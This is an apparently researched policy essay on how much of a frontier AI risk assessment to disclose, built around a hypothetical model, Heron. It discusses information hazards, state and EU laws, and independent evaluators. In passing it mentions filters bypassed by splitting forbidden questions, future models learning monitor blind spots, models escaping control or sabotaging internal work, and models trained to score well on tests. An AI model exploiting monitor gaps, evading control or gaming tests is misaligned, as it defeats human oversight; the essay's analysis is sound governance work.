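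Withholding the flaw that Heron found in the mail software could pass this test. A legislature could debate a rule that lets laboratories withhold unrepaired flaws for, say, 90 days, and nobody would have to mention the mail software. The White House did something similar in 2017 when it published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. Critics can read and attack the rules even when individual decisions stay secret.

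The classified benchmarks for covered frontier models pass Thompson's test at least in part. President Trump announced in a published order that the process would be classified, and named the official who would apply it. Hickok opposes the order but gives a reason for the secrecy: adversaries who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can detect. But Thompson's test requires debate as well as an announcement, and Trump announced the decision without debate or a vote in Congress.

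The order did not classify the review framework, but the government has withheld the text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the legal grounds that the Office of the National Cyber Director gave on October 30. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". It withheld that document under three Freedom of Information Act exemptions, which protect classified material, material that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal documents. A White House official had said in August that the framework was not classified, so either the official was mistaken, somebody classified at least part of it later, or the first exemption does not apply.

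The exemptions arguably meet Thompson's standard, because Congress debated and passed them in public and a court can check whether they fit, which is why the lawsuit matters. But they protect broad categories, and Congress has never considered whether the rules for reviewing AI models should belong to any of them. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that the exemption for internal documents does not cover an agency's "working law", the rules it applies in practice. It is unclear whether a voluntary framework counts as working law.

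Keeping the procedure secret also deprives people who never see the findings of any basis for judging them, because they can't tell whether the right officials reviewed a model, on sensible grounds, with a chance for someone to object. This damage continues with every model reviewed, whereas the secret about the mail software stops mattering once someone repairs it. Some parts of a procedure might still qualify for secrecy under Thompson's test, such as the exact order of the tests, which a developer could exploit. The government would have to say publicly that it was withholding those parts, and why.

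### Overseers with security clearances

Elected officials can read secrets on the public's behalf, as the House and Senate intelligence committees already do for spying. One could argue that a similar committee for AI would provide accountability without revealing anything to attackers.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar found in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that overseers of secret programmes depend on the officials they oversee. A committee learns about a secret programme mainly from the people who run it. It may not know what to ask for and has few ways to check whether an answer is complete. Judges usually lack the expertise to contradict an official who says that disclosure would be dangerous. The overseers also work in secret, so voters cannot tell whether a committee is diligent or has stopped asking questions.

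Budd's and Khanna's letters fit this account. Both cite the Wall Street Journal for the news that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. Neither mentions a briefing, though the two men may have known more than they could put in a public letter. The executive order does not help them. Hickok notes that it does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

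Congress could fix part of this by requiring regular reports and giving the auditors access. It would be harder to fix the committee's dependence on officials for its facts, or to show voters that the committee was doing its job. But Sagar accepts that governments need some secrets, so he looks to leaks by officials who discover wrongdoing rather than to publication. He is uneasy about leaks too, because a leaker chooses what to reveal and may have motives that nobody can check. Much of what the public knows about the CAISI halt and the contents of the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

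## The case for withholding

People who argue for withholding would keep much more secret than supporters of publication, who would still withhold the flaw in the mail software until someone repaired it. American officials have explained little of their reasoning, so the best versions of the case for withholding come mostly from a philosopher's catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, court rulings about spies and presidents, and lawyers' advice to AI companies.

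### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He writes that hardly anybody defends ignorance in general, but people accept it in many particular cases. For example, courts keep some facts from jurors, and doctors running a drug trial do not tell patients who got the placebo.

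A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the Heron assessment, the exact rewording that gets past the filters is a data hazard, because someone can copy it without understanding why it works.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Suppose Heron's testers delete the rewording and publish only that the filters fail when a user splits a forbidden question into several innocent ones. A skilled attacker could probably work out the rest in an afternoon, so deleting the details would not remove much of the danger.

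Attention hazards arise even from facts that are already public, so a finding isn't harmless just because "it's all on the internet anyway". There are far more ways to do harm than any attacker can investigate, and anything that narrows the search helps the attacker. Textbooks describe dozens of dangerous pathogens, but an assessment that ranked them by how much Heron helps with each would tell an attacker where to start. Bostrom points out that the better defenders get at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

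A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the person or organization making it. Bostrom describes serious academics who avoid a subject that attracts cranks, because working on it would make them look like cranks too. An AI company that reports three ways around its filters may look more careless than a rival that barely tested its filters and reported none. If the first company loses customers as a result, it has a reason to publish less next time, or to test less thoroughly.

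Data hazards are mostly in an assessment's dangerous findings and its account of safeguard weaknesses. Idea and attention hazards also occur in threat models, and sometimes in test scores, if testers break them down by type of attack. Signalling hazards can come from any part that makes the publisher look bad.

Bostrom's paper lists the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits, and it does not conclude that people should usually withhold such things. He also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The halt to CAISI's reports may have had a little of this effect, since news stories linked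 the halt to fears about Anthropic's Mythos. How much real attackers gain from published findings is a separate, empirical question.

### Sources and methods

Intelligence agencies protect how they learn things, their "sources and methods", as well as what they know. An AI test result can reveal how a government tests and what it fears. If the NSA announced that Heron could break into a particular kind of satellite modem, a foreign agency would learn that the NSA has a test for attacks on that modem, presumably because it worries about such attacks or wants to carry them out.

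The NSA works on both offensive hacking and defence, which makes its results more sensitive than CAISI's. A columnist at Semafor argued in August that the real use of the government's pre-release reviews is to give it a head start on learning what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both, the columnist wrote, and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway". The columnist was less comfortable with secrecy about the whole process, but suspected that the government did not yet have much to hide.

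A secret threshold is also harder to game. A developer who knew which score would make its model a covered frontier model could tune the model to land just below it. For much the same reason, the US tax authority keeps secret the formula it uses to pick returns for audit. Secrecy also burdens honest developers. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises AI companies on the executive order, notes that they may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that federal standards usually get.

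These are good reasons to withhold test methods, and some threat models and dangerous findings. They justify withholding scores only when the test is secret. When CAISI published scores on ExploitBench, a public test, a foreign agency learned that the American government worries about attacks on web browsers, but the agency could have guessed that without the scores.

Some supporters of publication accept part of this argument. Senator Budd wrote in his office's letter that the government cannot ignore the risk of adversaries stealing American technology, or of foreign states disrupting it by planting malicious instructions or corrupting the data models learn from.

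Officials have mostly named the concern without explaining it. No official has publicly confirmed that the reported worry about hacking and biological weapons was the reason for the June halt. Semafor asked in August why the White House was keeping its review framework private and got no reply. In October the National Cyber Director's office wrote to Protect Democracy that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny's account of the letter and its index contains no explanation of how seven pages about a voluntary procedure could do that. A description of the classified tests in the framework would explain the claim, but outsiders can't tell whether it contains one.

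### The mosaic argument

Officials who cannot identify a dangerous sentence can still argue that a harmless one would be dangerous in combination with others. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. David Pozen, then a law student, made the first detailed study of it in a 2005 note in the Yale Law Journal. In the summary that FreeGovInfo posted, he calls it a basic precept of intelligence gathering that items of little or no use separately can become significant together, because each helps to explain the others. American analysts work out other countries' plans this way, without needing spies or satellites. According to a WNYC Studios programme on Pozen's note, the government worries that other countries can do the same to the United States.

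The Supreme Court accepted the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The plaintiffs wanted the names of institutions and researchers that had worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War programme of experiments in controlling human behaviour. The court let the agency withhold names that looked harmless, because a foreign intelligence service might use them to identify a source. It said that a detail that seems trivial to an outsider may be "of great moment to one who has a broad view of the scene". Judges have continued to quote the line, including in an appeals court ruling that the national security blog emptywheel discusses.

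As an AI example, suppose Heron's testers publish scores by type of software, and mail servers stand out. A month later, a company that makes mail software issues an urgent update without saying what it fixes. A conference programme lists a talk by one of the testers on how mail servers handle attachments. An attacker who reads all three could guess roughly where the flaw was and look for organizations that have not installed the update. Language models make combining such clues much easier than it was in 2005, so the argument has probably become stronger.

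Pozen thinks the theory is essentially valid but that agencies have abused it, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when they began to assert it more aggressively. He mainly objects that they apply it in ways nobody could prove wrong. A requester cannot show that a fact will never combine with some other fact, and an agency can refuse to identify the other facts because doing so would reveal what it wants to protect. He wants judges to examine these claims more closely than precedent requires. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but that governments and others usually offer it as an argument.

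The main weakness of the mosaic argument is that it could justify withholding any of the seven parts of an assessment, so it doesn't help someone decide what to cut from the Heron report. The argument becomes useful when an official has to explain, at least to a judge in private, which pieces would combine and what an attacker could do with the result. An official could easily explain this for the mail software, and that would justify delaying the breakdown of scores for a few weeks, but not the total score.

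The National Cyber Director's office claimed that it could not reasonably separate out and release any part of its 60 pages. That is hard to defend for every page unless even the unremarkable passages are dangerous when combined. This is the mosaic argument, though Bot Mutiny does not report that the office used it.

### Candour

People write more frankly when they know who will read them. The Supreme Court gave the standard version of this argument in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), when it said that people who expect the public to see their remarks "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". (It ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes anyway, because a criminal trial needed them.)

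Two of Heron's nine testers think its biological conclusion is too confident. If their memo is published, the developer's lawyers may quote it, and a politician may accuse the two testers of helping the other side. Next time they might keep quiet, and officials would receive a unanimous but less honest assessment.

The deliberative process privilege in Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act protects advice and drafts that officials produce before a decision. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it to documents quite similar to AI risk assessments. Staff at two wildlife agencies had drafted opinions that a proposed rule on cooling water for power plants would probably put protected species in jeopardy. The agency writing the rule then changed it, and the wildlife agencies concluded in their final opinion that the new version would not.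 The court let them withhold the drafts, though the final opinion was public.

Much of the disagreement about AI assessments would be over drafts. Suppose a draft rated a model "high risk" and the final version rated it "low". The developer might have strengthened the model's filters in between, or someone might have pressured the testers. An outsider would want the draft to help find out which had happened. An official would object that if the testers had expected outsiders to read the draft, they would have written "medium" in the first place.

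Exemption 5's protection for deliberation fits the dissent and early versions of the conclusion and threat models. It does little to shield test scores, because courts generally do not treat purely factual material as deliberation, or the final conclusion, because by then the deliberation is over. The National Cyber Director's office cited the exemption for two documents. The first, a draft executive order on AI security dated May 24, is clearly deliberative, since President Trump signed the final order nine days later. The second, the review framework dated July 31, fits much less well, because an official said it was complete by the next day. The office may be relying on other parts of the exemption, which also protects presidential communications and legal advice.

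Companies have their own reasons to write cautiously. Ropes & Gray warns that someone suing a company might subpoena information about software flaws that the company had sent to the government's clearinghouse. An engineer who imagines a lawyer reading "we knew the filter was weak" to a jury will probably choose different words, or phone someone instead of writing it down. The history of intelligence estimates can help show whether publication makes assessments blander.

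### Commercial secrecy

A company that submits a model for testing lets outsiders see an unreleased product and sometimes how it was built. Bostrom counts the risk that a competitor will obtain such information as another kind of information hazard. The executive order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property and technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to a one-page summary from the House Republican Policy Committee. The order also promises confidentiality to developers who take part in reviews. Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the confidentiality terms before they agree, because the order leaves the details open.

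This argument is stronger than it first looks when testing is voluntary, because a company that expects its results to be published can decline the test, and then both the government and the public will know less about the model. This gives officials a reason to keep promises of confidentiality even when they would like to publish.

Most of what the National Cyber Director's office withheld in October falls under this heading. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages (27 emails and one letter) telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The office says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. Under a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, an agency can withhold commercial information if the company keeps it private and provided it under an assurance of privacy.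 The agency doesn't have to show that release would do the company substantial competitive harm. Releasing the names might also create a security risk, because a thief who wanted an unreleased model would learn whose networks to break into.

Commercial secrecy can justify withholding an unreleased model's scores and any details of the test methods that reveal how the model works or what it costs to run. It justifies little else. The likely route of an attack on a hospital, for example, is not a trade secret. A developer may lose sales if customers learn that its filter is weak, but that is true of any product defect, and withholding the information for that reason puts the company's interests ahead of its customers'. Secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part in the reviews. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms the White House had not briefed might stay out because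 they knew too little about the reviews.

### Test contamination

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions, and especially its answers, the model may memorize them, and its score will then partly measure memory. Researchers at Scale AI checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) by writing new problems to match a popular public test in style and difficulty. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the best models of the time did about as well on both.

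Test writers sometimes put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. But this works only if developers look for the string and nobody copies the questions without it.

Crash tests for cars have a similar problem, though it doesn't involve memorizing. The Associated Press article that ABC News carried contrasts the secrecy around AI tests with government crash tests, whose results are public. Public tests have made cars safer, but they also let manufacturers prepare for exactly what will be tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, began testing how cars withstand a crash to the front corner on the driver's side. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, and only one would have earned that rating again. Some manufacturers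 had strengthened only the driver's side.

If an AI tester keeps some questions private, developers cannot train on them, though outsiders cannot check them either. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that NIST's new platform would grade models on exclusive data.

Future AI models could exploit published weaknesses in safeguards without any human attacker being involved. Companies use automated monitors to watch what their AI systems do. If an assessment describes which actions the monitors miss, a future model may learn about the gap from its training data. This was part of Anthropic's reason for withholding details of its monitoring from the August risk report.

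Contamination is therefore a reason to withhold exact test questions and unfixed weaknesses, but not scores, since nobody can train a model to pass a test by knowing that Heron got 46 out of 100. Testers also no longer need to keep a set of questions secret once they retire it.

### When the conclusion is itself a hazard

None of these arguments, on its own, justifies hiding an overall conclusion such as "Heron greatly helps a competent criminal hacker". To withhold that, an official would have to show that the sentence itself is dangerous. Bostrom allows for this possibility when he writes that merely demonstrating that something can be done may encourage others to try it. (Some people would add the fear of panic.)

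The case for withholding a dangerous finding, at least for a while, is much stronger when the model's weights are public. Suppose the testers had instead found that Heron lets a beginner make a pandemic virus, a capability nobody had suspected in any model. If Heron is closed, its developer can switch it off immediately, and the testers can publish soon afterwards. If its weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. Publishing the conclusion would tell would-be attackers which model to download, and the health agencies that need the warning might take months to act on it.

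CAISI's published evaluations are the reverse of this, since all of them cover open-weight Chinese models. The danger of misuse doesn't explain that pattern well. Commercial secrecy explains it better, because CAISI has confidentiality agreements with the American companies and presumably had none with the Chinese developers.

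## The case for telling different readers different things

The arguments for publishing an assessment's conclusion are mostly compatible with those for withholding its test questions and the unrepaired flaws it describes. Graded disclosure means giving different parts of an assessment to different readers, or to the same readers at different times. Hospitals would learn that Heron helps ransom gangs, the maintainers of the mail software would learn about the flaw, and an outside expert would read the whole document and tell everyone else whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

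Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents a company's case for telling different readers different things. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to outside evaluators, who publish their own evidence and conclusions, so the public does not have to rely only on the company's summary.

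### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

AI companies have worked out in some detail which readers would see which parts of a biological risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which reflects its members' early thinking after discussions with experts.

Testers would tell the public what they were trying to find out, roughly how they did it, which models they tested, who the human participants were, broadly what they found, and what the study's limits were. They would report results on public tests in full. For other tests, they would publish one sample question with anything hazardous, such as the name of a virus, removed.

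Complete threat models and detailed methods and interpretations would go only to "trusted networks", which include government agencies, known researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. If a threat could do exceptional damage, even these networks would generally not see the full threat model.

Testers would share the most sensitive material only with people who need it to make a decision, such as the developer or national security officials. This covers specific ways to exploit a particular model, the data developers used to make a model better at biology, and private test sets. Testers could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

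The tiers are deliberately cautious. Information moves to a wider group only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard, so the burden of proof falls entirely on whoever wants to publish a finding.

Eight of the 18 items on the Forum's list can also change tier depending on the results. Some experts think that testers who say a model cannot do something dangerous should publish more than usual, so that others can check. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, its testers might publish little more than an overall risk level. This is sensible for any one report, but over time readers, including attackers, would learn that a thin report suggests a dangerous model. A developer could prevent this only by writing thin reports about harmless models as well.

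The experts disagreed on how much to disclose about "model enhancements", the extra tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Many wanted this to be public, but the Forum did not find enough agreement and put it in the middle tier. Without this information, Heron's 46 break-ins out of 100 mean little, because a reader cannot tell whether the testers spent two hours or two months trying to raise the score. The Forum suggests that testers could at least publish the number of hours they spent.

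Hospitals have no procedure for joining a trusted network. A DNA supplier might qualify as an important vendor, but a network that included every American hospital would hardly be restricted. A public outline would be the useful document for the people who most need the hospital threat model, but the Forum does not clearly provide for one.

### Redactions that readers can assess

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that companies publish risk reports with a stated redaction policy and flag any redactions that affect the conclusion. Readers would then know how much they are taking on trust.

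Suppose the Heron report has two blacked-out passages. One hides the rewording that gets past the filters, with a note that the conclusion would be the same without it. The other hides part of the biology trial, with a note that the low rating for biological risk depends on it. A reader can ignore the first cut and ask an external reviewer about the second. Without the notes, a critic couldn't tell which one to press the company about. The stated policy also helps, because readers can compare the company's reason for each cut with the reasons it said it would accept.

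METR has a similar right when it reviews Anthropic's work. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August report and explains that METR may disclose whether Anthropic cut anything from the review and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing text.

A flag can occasionally be a hazard too. An attacker would be interested to read "We removed the reason this model is dangerous in biology", especially if anyone can download the model, which is a reason to word a few flags vaguely. The more common problem is that the company writes the flags, so it could hide a weak argument by marking the cut as unimportant. An external reviewer who sees the full text can catch this, so the proposal works much better with one.

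### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect the following January. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

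Such a company must publish its safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the transparency report.

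The company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require the company to weigh the public's need for the information against these concerns, as the Seoul commitment arguably does, so it can cut a passage when necessary to protect a trade secret, however useful that passage would be to a hospital.

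SB 53 sets different rules for models while a company is using them only internally. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, without naming companies, but it does not have to publish anything about the summaries.

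A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company with these duties, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

"Catastrophic risk" here covers only single incidents in which the model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". A gang that directs Heron step by step through a hospital's network is overseeing it, so Heron's developer could argue that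 it need not mention the hospital threat, even though hospitals would want to read that finding most.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the bill would have required developers to send a redacted safety protocol to the state's attorney general and homeland security division, and to show the attorney general the unredacted version on request. Developers would also have had to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to repeat them.

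New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the changes replaced much of the bill's text with California's. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

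The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same grounds for redaction as California's and the same duty to describe each cut. It removes the attorney general's right to the unredacted protocol. Companies will send their confidential summaries every quarter to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may share these summaries with other government bodies. California's SB 53 expressly allows officials to share incident reports and reports from employees, but has no such provision for the summaries.

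New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, against 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. (The clause that keeps the internal-use summaries out of public records cites the section on published documents instead of the one that creates the summaries, which looks like a drafting slip.)

### Federal override

The federal government may override both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and that President Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override them.

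Congress has considered several bills that would override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted one that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The narrower FRONTIER Act would require transparency, independent audits and incident reports, and would displace state law for three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill.

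*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled at the end of November, with Democrats due to take control of both houses in January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). For now the two state laws stand, and a federal law could weaken them or add the audits they lack.

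### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union relies much more on a government reader. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they are doing so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The company can redact the report only where a national security law that applies to it requires this. In the report, it must justify releasing the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it modelled and measured the risks, describe the limits of its safeguards, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs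 from each relevant test. An official can use the samples to check whether the model failed a task or the testers scored it incorrectly.

The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

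From August 2, 2026, the AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines give companies a stronger reason to be truthful with the AI Office than California's penalties give them to be truthful with the public. But Europeans have to trust the office to read the reports well and act on them.

### Where the parts of the Heron assessment would go

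The state laws and the EU Code apply to developers, so the table covers a case where Heron's developer wrote the assessment and is about to release the model. It also extends the Forum's biological tiers to hacking. Some entries are judgment calls, because none of the three schemes uses exactly these seven parts.

| Part | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Frontier Model Forum's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
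| Overall conclusion | Public summary, if the risk counts as catastrophic | AI Office in full; sometimes a public summary | Public, unless it confirms a new threat |
| Threat models | No separate duty to publish them | AI Office | Trusted networks; the gravest stay mostly private |
| Test scores | Public summary of results | AI Office; the public sees at most an outline | Public in full for public tests, in outline for others |
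| Test methods | General approach, in the published framework | AI Office, with sample inputs and outputs | Outline public, details to trusted networks |
| Specific dangerous findings | Company may redact them | AI Office, where they are part of the test results | Trusted networks or private, depending on the danger |
| Weaknesses of safeguards | Company may redact them | AI Office | Private until fixed, or for a set period |
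| Uncertainty or dissent | No specific duty, but the company must not mislead | AI Office gets the uncertainties, though not necessarily the dissent | Limits of the study are public |

California has no equivalent of the AI Office. The state receives confidential summaries about internal use and reports of incidents, but nobody outside the company has to read the unredacted assessment of a model it is releasing. If Heron's developer redacts the description of the weakness in the model's filters, the company may keep the full text for five years without anyone outside reading it. SB 53 gives the public more than the EU Code does, but it lacks the trusted reader on whom most of the case for graded disclosure depends.

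None of the schemes clearly provides for the two testers who thought the biological conclusion was too confident. A company can describe uncertainty in general terms without saying that some of its own staff disagreed. California protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they go to the attorney general, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger". The two testers would probably not qualify just because they found a conclusion overconfident.

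### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies, and in October Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR.

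An evaluator who works inside the company can notice what a report leaves out. Heron's developer might hand over an accurate assessment without mentioning that it had cut the biology trial short. Someone who attends meetings and reads internal messages could find out. This partly answers the objection that overseers learn only what the people they oversee choose to tell them.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. As Stanton describes the outline, a company would assess the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents, and would share key sensitive information with independent evaluators, regulators or both. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release or stop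 internal use, but only through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had suggested a similar division for security. A developer would publish a high-level description of how it protects its models from theft, and would give the details to a designated agency on request. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports.

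Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors, however, have legal powers and keep most of what they learn confidential. The comparison supports letting outsiders into AI companies, but it is a weak precedent for publishing what they find.

### What securities law makes a company disclose

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the material risks of investing, and investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading. Rivals can read it too, so the company has to reveal some things it would rather keep private.

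A prospectus is a poor substitute for a risk assessment, because it covers harm to other people only so far as that harm would cost shareholders money. If Heron helped a gang shut down a hospital and nobody could hold the developer liable, investors might have little to worry about. Under both state laws, by contrast, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage when officials decide whether a risk is catastrophic.

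### Who decides what to cut

Under both state laws, the company decides what to black out of its own documents. The attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the rules, and the unredacted text, stored for five years, would then be useful evidence. But officials need a reason to suspect a bad redaction before they sue, and the text that would give them one is blacked out.

Companies also have motives for redaction that are unrelated to attackers. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason may well be a good one, since a faster race would also be dangerous, but a company that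 cared only about its lead would give the same reason.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions on similar grounds whether the AI industry should police itself at all. It points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Amodei does not defend self-regulation as a complete solution either, and wrote in November that nobody should trust large technology companies to provide a complete solution.

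New York's original bill offered a simple remedy by letting a public official see the full text on request. Even if the official read only some reports, companies would have a reason to cut less because any report might be checked, much as taxpayers are more careful because they might be audited, though most never are. The alternative in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was to require annual audits by independent assessors. The Future of Privacy Forum lists these audits among the provisions that legislators left out of SB 53.

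Both remedies create new copies of dangerous information. The Congressional Research Service warned about the federal review scheme that a government store of model secrets would attract thieves, and this warning also applies to a state attorney general's office. An official could reduce the danger by reading the sensitive passages on the company's premises and taking no copy.

### Whether a trusted reader stays independent

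Anthropic says that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

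The last of these objections seems the most serious and the easiest to fix. An evaluator that must ask for access each year has a reason to avoid embarrassing findings, however honest its staff are. A law that guaranteed access would remove that reason, and Amodei's November outline would make access compulsory. The social ties are harder to address because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know one another. Licensing could help if the government, rather than the company, assigned the evaluators.

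Government readers can face the same pressure as a nonprofit if they depend on companies for access or on politicians for their budgets. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, and two former officials say its staff now report informally to the White House. The AI Office is better placed because developers who want to sell in Europe cannot simply stop dealing with the Commission.

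Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that other researchers need to see the evidence even when the evaluator is perfectly independent. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on existing tests. An evaluator who says "we saw the evidence and the risk is low" is therefore reporting a judgment, which other researchers cannot improve on or turn into a standard without seeing the evidence. METR's own account supports this. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

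Cotra's argument is strongest for loss of control. The public loses little by trusting an outside expert who confirms that a particular rewording gets past Heron's filters, because another expert who repeated the test would probably get much the same result. But experts who read the same evidence may disagree about whether a swarm of AI agents would turn on its developer. The answer then depends partly on which expert is chosen, so the public loses more by taking it on trust.

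### Models that never reach the public

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time thieves could steal the model, and because it may be writing the company's code and helping to build its successor, it could also sabotage the company's work. California and New York require transparency reports only when a company makes a model available to others. The EU's rules have a similar gap, because the AI Act's preamble says that a developer's obligations should not cover a model it uses purely internally, unless the model is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

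Tying disclosure to release also leads to rushed reports, because companies are usually in a hurry to release a model. The EU Code makes some allowance for this by letting a company acting in good faith deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version on time. A strict rule could give a company one more reason to keep its best model to itself.

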